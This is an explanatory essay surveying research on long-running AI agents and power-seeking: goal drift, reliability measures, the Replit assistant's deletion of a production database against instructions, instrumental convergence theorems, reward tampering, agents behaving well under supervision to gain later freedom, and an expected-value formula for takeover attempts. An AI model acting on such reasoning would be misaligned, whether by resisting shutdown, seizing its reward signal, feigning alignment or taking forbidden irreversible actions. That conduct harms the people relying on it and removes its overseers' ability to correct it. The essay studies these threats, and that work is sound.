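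The agents seem to have drifted by copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as in the adding task, though Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive. The length of the record did not seem to be the main cause. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, drift mostly stayed low. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, the agents drifted more as the nonsense piled up.

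Newer models resist the pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test with clearer instructions and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Reasoning models did better, but several seemed to recognize the right goal and still didn't return to it. After the longest temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. The others typically invested new money correctly but failed to sell what the fund already held.

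The takeover resembles a common way of saving money, in which a cheap model starts a job and a stronger one finishes it. The test is still contrived, with ten runs per condition, and results from a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Menon and colleagues also point out that holding firmly to a goal, though useful when the goal is right, makes an agent harder to correct when the goal is wrong.

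Small mistakes can do more damage when an agent runs a business for months, because each order affects later stock and cash. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents operate a simulated vending machine. The subtasks were very simple, so any failure should come from loss of coherence over time rather than from difficulty. They found that agents' performance often deteriorated over long periods. A successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a later test. A vending machine offers few chances to do serious harm, but the decline suggests that an agent's first week may be a poor guide to its later performance, even on easy tasks.

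### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Average success rates hide much of what a user needs to know about errors. An agent that always fails at the same 10% of jobs is easier to manage than one that fails at a random 10%, because its user can learn which jobs to keep. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

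- Consistency: whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with rephrased instructions, reformatted data and faulty tools.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how bad the consequences are.

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline service requests, running each task five times. Each task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, while one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36.

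Overall reliability improved only slightly in two years, although accuracy rose a lot. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Models handled broken tools well but could have trouble when a user reworded a request. Their estimates of their average chance of success became more accurate, but their ability to identify which particular answers were wrong did not reliably improve.

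Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score so that a good average would not hide rare disasters. The most recent leading models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind. The drop in violations may matter more for accident risk than the flat overall score, because an agent that solves a problem differently each time does little harm if every solution is acceptable. The evidence comes from only two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, and another language model judged the violations.

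How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that programming assistants became popular despite their errors because a person reviews the code before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on one job in ten may be a good assistant under that kind of review but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an AI assistant from Replit, a software tools company, deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A production database holds the data that a live service is using. If the assistant had written a faulty line of code instead, someone could have corrected it later, but deleted data cannot be recovered unless there is a copy somewhere else.

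An agent's skill at repairing errors makes no difference when the action is irreversible. A hypothetical agent that performs 1,000 actions a day, errs on one in 1,000 and repairs nine errors in ten would leave one lasting error every ten days on average. If ten of its daily actions were irreversible, such as deleting records or sending payments, it would get one of those wrong every 100 days on average at the same error rate. A company running 500 such agents would average five irreversible errors a day.

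Greater capability helps only if it makes the agent less likely to err. The company can do more by changing the agent's permissions. Backups make most deletions reversible, and requiring a person to approve payments prevents some errors. But an agent is more useful when it can finish a job without waiting for anyone, which gives the company a reason to loosen these limits. As people trust agents with longer jobs, they are likely to let them take more irreversible actions.

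### Accidents or wrong goals?

Much of the literature on AI risk worries about a capable system that steadily pursues the wrong goal. The Replit case looks more like a blunder. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which type of failure becomes more common as tasks get longer and models more capable. Their method splits error into a consistent part and a random part:

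error = bias² + variance

Suppose two agents each have to keep a greenhouse at 20°C. One always sets it to 23°C. The other sets it to 17°C or 23°C with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the steady agent's error is all bias and the erratic agent's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so the steady agent scores 0 and the erratic one scores 1.

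Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually running each item at least 30 times. As the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run.

Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. The researchers compared runs on the same question and found that longer-than-usual runs were much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The comparison doesn't show that length causes incoherence, though, since a model may write more because it has become confused.

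Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become more random as models grew, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which target to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

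Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents by misbehaving unpredictably, and that it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. One reason they give is that a language model is not naturally an optimizer, and making any complicated system behave like one takes a lot of work. The other is that random errors build up over a series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging many answers to the same question reduces the variance, but an agent acting in the world usually can't take an action 30 times and average the results.

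Critics on the forum LessWrong objected mainly to drawing that conclusion from the measurements. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with tiny errors can have a high incoherence score, and that the score doesn't show whether the model would coherently pursue goals against people's interests. A rock is perfectly coherent by the same measure. RobertM also complained that the study largely assumes models don't hide their goals. A commenter on the post who appears to have co-written the study agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion.

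The objection about the score is strong. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 10 to 1 while its variance falls from 10 to 4. The random share of its errors rises from 50% to 80%, even though both kinds of error have fallen. The score also doesn't measure how much harm an error does, and a rare but consistent failure could be worse than many random ones. Developers also have a commercial reason to make agents coherent, because they want agents that finish long jobs, and an agent whose actions work against each other finishes few.

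The industrial-accident prediction fits the failures of current agents reasonably well, but it is a much weaker forecast for future ones. Hägele and colleagues note that they chose tasks with well-defined right answers, where what the developers rewarded was close to what they wanted. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because greater capability reduces randomness and helps a model learn its training objective but does not correct a mistake in that objective.

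## Why would planning further ahead give an agent reasons to seek power?

Money, computing power, access to other systems and staying switched on would help an agent reach many different goals, including faulty, unintended ones. Securing them usually takes effort now and brings benefits later, so they are worth pursuing only if the agent gives enough weight to the future. This is the main reason to expect agents with longer planning horizons to seek power more. Computer scientists have proved versions of this claim for simplified agents, but philosophers dispute how far the proofs apply to real ones.

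An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or freedom of action as a means to other goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental ones, including survival, self-improvement, acquiring resources and keeping their present goals. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers, and would have to stop if someone turned it off. It would therefore have reasons to acquire computers and to avoid being turned off, even if it did not value power or survival for their own sake.

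### When waiting pays

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step from now on. Alternatively, it can earn nothing for 10 steps while it gathers resources, then earn 2 at every step after that. Which plan is better depends on its discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. The total values are:

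start now: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

wait: 2γ¹⁰ + 2γ¹¹ + … = 2γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ)

Waiting wins when 2γ¹⁰ exceeds 1, which happens when γ exceeds about 0.933.

| Discount factor | Value of starting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 23.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 180.9 |

An agent with a fixed deadline and no discounting faces a similar choice. It earns T over T steps if it starts now and 2(T − 10) if it waits, so waiting earns more only if T is greater than 20.

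An agent must be more patient for a slower investment to be worthwhile. If gathering resources takes d steps and multiplies later earnings by m, gathering them first is worthwhile when the agent's discount factor γ exceeds m^(−1/d). If doubling its earnings takes 10 steps, γ must be above about 0.933. If it takes 100 steps, γ must be above about 0.993.

Avoiding shutdown also matters more to a patient agent. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and has a one in 1,000 chance of being shut down for good at each step. Removing that risk would raise the value of its future by about 1% if γ is 0.9 and by about 10% if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.9999, its future would be worth about eleven times as much. A far-sighted agent could therefore justify great effort to remove a risk that a short-sighted one would ignore.

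The planning horizon is what matters in all these cases. The agent left to solve unrelated mathematics problems over a weekend would have no reason to invest in anything. Greater capability instead affects whether an agent can think of a plan for gaining resources and whether the plan would work. The discount factor is a simplification. Nobody can look up γ inside a language model, and whether training gives such models long-term goals is a separate question.

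### Most goals favour keeping options open

The waiting example covers a single goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what agents with different goals would have in common. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states and each action leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

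Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power that a state s gives an agent, they take many possible reward functions, work out the most the agent could earn from s under each one, subtract the reward for s itself (which the agent can no longer affect), and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward from following an optimal policy starting from s. The factor at the front converts this total into an amount per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

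Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever, as after a shutdown, has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

These values depend on which reward functions go into the average, and nobody knows which goals future agents will have. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem with an argument from symmetry. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or continue to one of three places, A, B and C, where it can stay. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and the three places, and each is a different reward function. If the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, shutdown is best under the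 6 reward functions that give it a reward of 4, and continuing is best under the other 18.

The general proof works by swapping rewards between outcomes. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives a function that makes continuing the best choice. So in any set of reward functions made by reshuffling the same rewards, at least half must favour the action that keeps more options open. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the action with fewer options can never win. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

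The theorem has two versions, which cover different values of the discount factor γ. The first holds for every γ, but only if the futures available after one action include a copy of every future available after the other, with the same timing. Few environments meet this condition. The second covers agents that maximize average reward, the limiting case where γ equals 1. These agents disregard whatever they gain or lose on the way, so the symmetry only has to hold among the places where they could end up, which is much more common. Turner and colleagues derive their conclusion about shutdown from this second version.

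A shorter planning horizon weakens the tendency, as a change to the invented example shows. Suppose shutdown is immediate but A, B and C are 10 steps further away, with no reward along the way. If the four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions that favour continuing is 0.75 × γ¹⁰.

| Discount factor | Share of reward functions that favour continuing |
|---|---|
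| 0.9 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 68% |
| Very close to 1 | 75% |

An agent with a random goal would choose to continue more often than not only if its discount factor γ, the weight it gives each time step relative to the one before, exceeds about 0.96. A shorter-sighted agent would more often choose to shut down at once.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that short-sighted agents might still tend to accumulate short-term power, while far-sighted agents might tend to accumulate long-term power. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents with a discount factor (γ) near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

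Gaining power isn't always optimal, even in their model. In one of their environments, one action keeps three final outcomes open and another keeps only two. The first gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3). But it is a detour for an agent that prefers one of the other two outcomes, so it is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

No real agent acts optimally in our complicated world. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define power relative to the policies an agent can actually find. In one example, an agent can reach five possible end states, with random rewards between 0 and 1. Its power is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6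 if it knows how to reach all five. An agent can therefore become more powerful without acquiring anything, by getting better at using what it has.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They require only that an agent's decision-making is retargetable, meaning that reshuffling the rewards can change the agent's choices. If n different reshufflings would each turn an agent from shutdown to some other action, then at least n times as many reward functions lead it to avoid shutdown as to accept it.

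Both theorems cover reward functions in general, but developers train agents toward particular goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only the goals that would have produced the same behaviour as the agent's real goal throughout training. The paper's example is an agent trained to play CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

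Krakovna and Kramár then imagine that a trained agent enters an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Training has not settled how much reward the agent's learned goal gives to states it never visited, so swapping the rewards of two such states produces another goal that fits the training just as well. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of an unvisited state the agent could visit repeatedly produces a goal that favours carrying on. With n such repeatable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is nine.

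A state is suitable only if the agent's expected number of visits to it, discounted by γ, is more than 1. If the agent reaches a state on its tenth step and then stays there, γ has to exceed about 0.82. A higher γ means a longer planning horizon and makes more states suitable, which increases the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

The proof rests on several simplifying assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramár list:

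- Training gives the agent a goal.
- The goal is a random choice from those that fit the training.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The random choice and the complete break from training are the least plausible assumptions for a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about computers, shutdown and obedience before anyone makes it an agent. Krakovna and Kramár also count the reward for shutdown only once, while the agent can collect other rewards repeatedly. In the model of Turner and colleagues, a shut-down agent keeps receiving its final state's reward forever. Counting the shutdown reward only once makes it easier for other states to yield more total reward. Because of these assumptions, the theorem's percentages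 aren't forecasts, but it does show that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out resistance to shutdown later.

### Controlling the reward itself

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a more alarming conclusion without counting goals. They consider an agent that learns from experience what produces its reward and makes long-term plans to get more of it.

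In one thought experiment, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward depending on either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the lens. If its reward goes up, it has found a way to earn the maximum whatever happens to the world.

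From then on, the greatest danger to the agent's reward is that something will disturb the camera. According to an article in Startup Daily, the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, which would put it in competition with people for all the usable energy on Earth. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford summary, describes people being left with no energy for things like growing food. The planning horizon matters here, as in the shutdown calculation above, because removing a tiny risk to the camera is worth very little to an agent with a γ of 0.9 but a great deal to one with a γ of 0.9999.

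Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make six assumptions, in outline:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its unknown environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the explanation its designers intended and against the one in which only the signal matters.
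4. An experiment to tell the two explanations apart costs little under either of them.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent, such as humanity, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tries to control its reward signal, and the last two to an agent that succeeds against human opposition. An agent that satisfies only the first four might do nothing worse than cheat on its tests, because it can't defeat anyone. Cohen accepts this limit in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He doesn't expect merely human-level AI to threaten humanity's existence, except by helping to create something more advanced. He still estimates a 39% chance of existential catastrophe, using figures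 he calls optimistic. If developers make no effort to avoid the assumptions, he gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent they build would violate at least one. These percentages are his own judgements and don't follow from the argument.

A common objection is that developers use reward to shape an agent, but the agent need not pursue reward itself. A chess program that just tries to win earns a high reward without considering any other way to get it. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue that. Having learned this strategy, the agent would have reason to try it elsewhere.

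Cohen's reply is strongest for agents that keep learning from reward as they work. Most language-model agents receive no reward after training, so there may be no reward signal for them to seize. An agent can also understand where its reward comes from without pursuing it, just as a student can know how a teacher marks essays and care only about the subject. But if training did produce an agent that pursued reward for its own sake, most of Cohen's argument would apply to it.

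Designers can also try to remove the incentive. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that an agent should judge future outcomes by its current reward function. The agent would then gain nothing by rewriting the function to give higher scores. This doesn't remove the incentive to put a piece of paper in front of the camera, which leaves the reward function unchanged but feeds it false information. Cohen exempts essentially myopic agents, which plan only a short way ahead, and agents that stay close to imitating people.

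### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent won't necessarily pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his own aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Similarly, in the waiting example, an agent with a γ of 0.9 would benefit from doubling its earnings, but not enough to make up for ten steps without any.

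Some of Gallow's colleagues have suggested that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about what it wants. He is only partly right, because a more capable agent should have a better chance of gaining power and need less time to do it, whatever its goals are.

Gallow also tests Bostrom's claim by supposing that an agent's desires are random and asking which choices would then be rational. When the agent makes a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the rational one. With three or more actions, the agent is more likely to choose those with more predictable results, but the effect can be small. In one example, it chooses the three actions 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. Gallow sees no general reason why acquiring resources or technology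 would be the more predictable option. If the agent improved its own mind, the future might become less predictable, since it can't know what it would choose afterwards.

Over a series of decisions, Gallow finds two further biases:

- The agent tends to keep choices open. If it can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's different one, and there are ten prizes in all, random desires favour waiting on the first day nine times out of ten.
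- The agent often tends to keep its present desires. In a simple case, it can choose between two outcomes later, or change its desires now in a way that commits it to one of them. Keeping its desires wins about two times in three, because the better of two random options usually beats a third.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, an agent that judges plans by its current goal will often predict that changing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, and may therefore resist the change.

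An agent that prefers having more choices may still risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an agent choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it lives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more of its possible plans begin with playing. Gallow adds that a future without people might offer fewer choices, since other agents create many of the decisions anyone faces. He concludes that random desires provide at best weak support for the claim that superintelligence would be catastrophic by default.

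Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but that depends on what the action is compared with. Gathering computers may help an agent calculate π more than doing nothing would, but less than just starting the calculation. To predict what an agent will do, we therefore have to compare gaining power with the agent's other options.

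### How should we count possible goals?

Gallow's results and those of Turner and colleagues both rely on counting goals, and the count depends on what we treat as separate outcomes. In the roulette game, surviving two rounds and surviving three are different outcomes that the agent may value quite differently. An agent that wants to earn money for its owner would hardly care how many rounds it had survived, and would take the safe option immediately if dying stopped it from earning.

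The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same weakness against Turner and colleagues. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argued that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), he raises three against Turner and colleagues, two of which concern counting.

In his first example, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reshuffled reward functions favour entering it. In the invented example with A, B and C, dividing shutdown into 97 kinds of sheep-counting would make entering Dreamland the best choice for 97% of the reshuffled reward functions.

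Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents safe. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with this second reply but thinks it undermines the original argument, because if turning one state into many doesn't change what an agent would do, we can't infer much about its behavior from shutdown being only one state.

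Thorstad's other objection is that reshuffled goals may not be goals an agent could easily have had. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could swap the values he gives to these outcomes on paper, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes would make most reshuffled versions of his values criminal without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an agent that learns about people's values from reasonably good training doesn't get its goals at random.

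Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, that some reshuffled reward functions are more likely than others, and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Krakovna and Kramár consider only goals that fit the training, but they still choose among those goals at random.

The best reply to Thorstad is that developers want agents with useful goals rather than random ones. They want agents that increase revenue, run experiments or defend a network for months, and more money, computing power, access and running time would help with all of these. An agent that pursues sales over a year has a reason to avoid being switched off before the year ends, however many other possible goals would favour shutdown. Economic demand may therefore make goals that benefit from power much more common than they would be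 if goals were chosen at random. But this reply doesn't address Thorstad's other point, that an agent may also value things that make it unwilling to gain power by harmful means.

### Some power, or enough to disempower people

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He mainly disputes the third. For example, he is glad to earn a salary, which is a modest form of power, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Few people want to rule the world, and most wouldn't enjoy it.

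Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't show that an agent that avoids shutdown would also try to control people. Turner and colleagues count an agent as gaining power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which could include saving whales or benefiting humanity. They say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power would take it from others. If an agent's goals were catastrophic for other reasons, its resistance to shutdown would make it harder to stop, but Thorstad thinks the theorem gives little reason to expect such goals.

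A version of the waiting example helps to show what an attempt at takeover would require. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by doing its job. It could instead spend d steps, earning nothing, on an attempt to take control that succeeds with probability p. Success multiplies its earnings by m forever, and failure means permanent shutdown. The attempt is worth more than the job when

p × m × γᵈ > 1

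Suppose a takeover would take 1,000 steps and increase the agent's earnings a thousandfold. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the attempt is worth less to the agent than its job, even if success is certain. With a γ of 0.9999, the attempt is worth more if its chance of success is above about 0.11%. Patience can therefore matter a great deal when the gain is large but distant. The gain must also be large by the agent's own standards. If takeover would only double its earnings, the same patient agent would need a chance of success above 55%.

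Many goals give an agent little to gain from power. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building up resources or eliminating rivals would just delay the milk. A goal to keep increasing profits, or to make sure that a camera shows a 1 forever, is more dangerous because additional resources always help at least a little. The formula also leaves out any value the agent places on people. If the agent would lose more from harming them than it would gain from control, it won't try to take control, however patient it is. Thorstad argues that to seek catastrophic power, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans or far too much weight to some other goal. He thinks minor errors in training are unlikely to produce either.

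*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, partly answers the critics. Tarsney agrees that instrumental convergence often predicts little, because many choices have no clear ranking by power. One option might bring an agent money and another allies, and which is more useful depends on its goals. But an option that gives nearly absolute power is better than almost any alternative on any reasonable ranking. The theory should therefore predict behaviour best where agents could gain that much control. Today's agents face few such choices, if any, so the theory is a weak guide to what they will do in ordinary work.

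This makes it hard to judge a capable, far-sighted agent by its record. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, argues that such an agent, if misaligned, would behave as people prefer for as long as it expected them to penalize anything else. By waiting, it would give up a little now and gain more freedom to act later. An agent that shared its developers' goals would behave just as well, so the developers could not tell which kind they had from years of good conduct under close supervision.

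## Would trained systems have far-reaching goals, and could capable ones be built without them?

An agent that behaves well now so that it can have more freedom later must care about something beyond its current task. Training might produce such agents, but an agent can finish a long task without caring what happens afterwards. Nobody has shown that current training methods reliably create or prevent far-reaching goals. Researchers have proposed ways to build capable systems without such goals, but the evidence so far comes mostly from small experiments and mathematical arguments.

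### How training could produce far-reaching goals

Developers can score many long tasks only at the end. A finished program passes or fails its tests, but the hundred steps that led to it have no scores of their own. Reinforcement learning therefore has to strengthen early steps based on a result that comes much later. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple method for this with its R1 model in 2025. The method scores the final answer and applies that score equally to everything the model wrote on the way. A gain at step 100 then counts as much as one at step 3, so the discount factor within the task is effectively 1.

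Training encourages patience only until the task is scored. Suppose an agent's training tasks last at most 200 steps. Nothing after step 200 affects a reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages the agent from caring about what happens later. An agent that wants a program to pass its tests would earn the same rewards as one that wants the program to keep working for years. Waiting years for a score would make training extremely slow, so developers have a practical reason to keep training tasks much shorter than the projects they hope to automate. Whether an agent's goals extend beyond the length of its training tasks depends on how those goals generalize.

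*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives reasons to expect trained systems to have far-reaching goals. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was trained to follow instructions in English but also followed them in French, as if it had learned to follow instructions in general. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann suggest that goals could similarly generalise to longer timescales, because a goal without a time limit may be simpler for a network to represent than the same goal with one. They also note that language models often solve longer versions of the algorithmic problems they were trained on.

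These examples are better evidence about skills than about goals. Learning to add longer numbers than it saw in training doesn't give a model a goal. The French example is reassuring in one respect, since an agent that generalized obedience over time would still obey an instruction to stop. The danger comes from generalizing some other goal. Many tasks require resources, for instance, so training could reinforce acquiring resources for its own sake. In a toy experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, an agent collected keys to open boxes, and there were always more boxes than keys. When the researchers provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

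Training may also preserve a far-sighted goal better than a short-sighted one. If a short-sighted agent has learned a goal that conflicts with its reward, it acts on the goal at once, scores badly, and training changes the goal. A far-sighted agent with such a goal, if it understands that it is being trained, can earn the reward now so that training leaves its goal unchanged. This explains how the goal could last but not where it would come from, because the agent must already have the goal and understand training before the effect can begin. A goal that the developers intended would survive just as well.

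Carlsmith adds two reasons to expect agentic planning, which he calls usefulness and by-products. People and institutions have objectives that take years, such as running a factory or winning an election, and will pay for systems that can plan toward them. Developers could also produce planning unintentionally, if a system they train hard on another task, such as predicting text, learns to plan because planning helps with that task. He put the chance of strong incentives to build APS systems at 80%, assuming they become feasible by 2070. But an APS system need not have long-term objectives, so his argument more directly supports the prediction that systems will plan than the prediction that they will care about the distant future.

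By late 2026, products such as OpenAI's automated research intern show clear commercial demand for AI that can do longer tasks. But a long-running agent's direction may come from outside the model. As Shkolnikov (2026) observes in *Artificial Id*, the software around most current models sets the objective, checks the result and decides when to retry or stop.

Shkolnikov proposes moving some of that control into the agent, as a drive that persists from one task to the next. In a small simulation, a controller with 20 adjustable numbers steered a body around a virtual Petri dish. The controller's lifetime ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and when it expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the body. No controller received a reward or any information about its lifetime. In one version, the share of time the body spent near food still rose from 3% to between 68% and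 86%. In another, the controllers evolved an unintended solution, a constant backward push that kept the body near food without using the sensors.

The simulation is very different from a language model, but it suggests another way persistent behaviour could develop. If operators keep and copy the agents that last longest, they may select for persistence, whatever goal they wrote in the instructions.

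### Long tasks without long-term goals

An agent can plan a one-year project carefully and be indifferent to what happens afterward. If it cares only about results before a fixed deadline, it gains nothing from investments that pay off later or from avoiding a later shutdown. It still has an incentive to make investments that pay off before the deadline and to avoid being shut down before then. A deadline also provides less protection as tasks get longer, and an agent that runs indefinitely may not have one.

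Some writers have tried to derive goals from rationality. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge you a little for each trade until you are back where you started with less money. They argue that a capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would choose as if it were maximizing a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and would therefore pursue a goal.

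The AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed the last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history, though nobody would say the robot was trying to achieve anything. To predict that an agent will seek power, we have to assume that it cares about outcomes in the world, and coherence doesn't imply that it does.

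The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that the theorems people usually cite don't show that every agent must maximize expected utility to avoid needless losses. Suppose an agent prefers a trip to Rome with $10 to the same trip without it, but has no preference between either and a hike in the Alps. It might swap Rome with $10 for the hike, then swap the hike for Rome alone, and end up $10 worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, without ranking Rome against the hike. Thornley has since proposed deliberately training agents to have such a lack of preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, so that they wouldn't give anything up to delay a shutdown.

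Shah and Thornley's arguments weaken the claim that every sufficiently capable agent must have far-reaching goals, but training or commercial demand could still produce agents with such goals.

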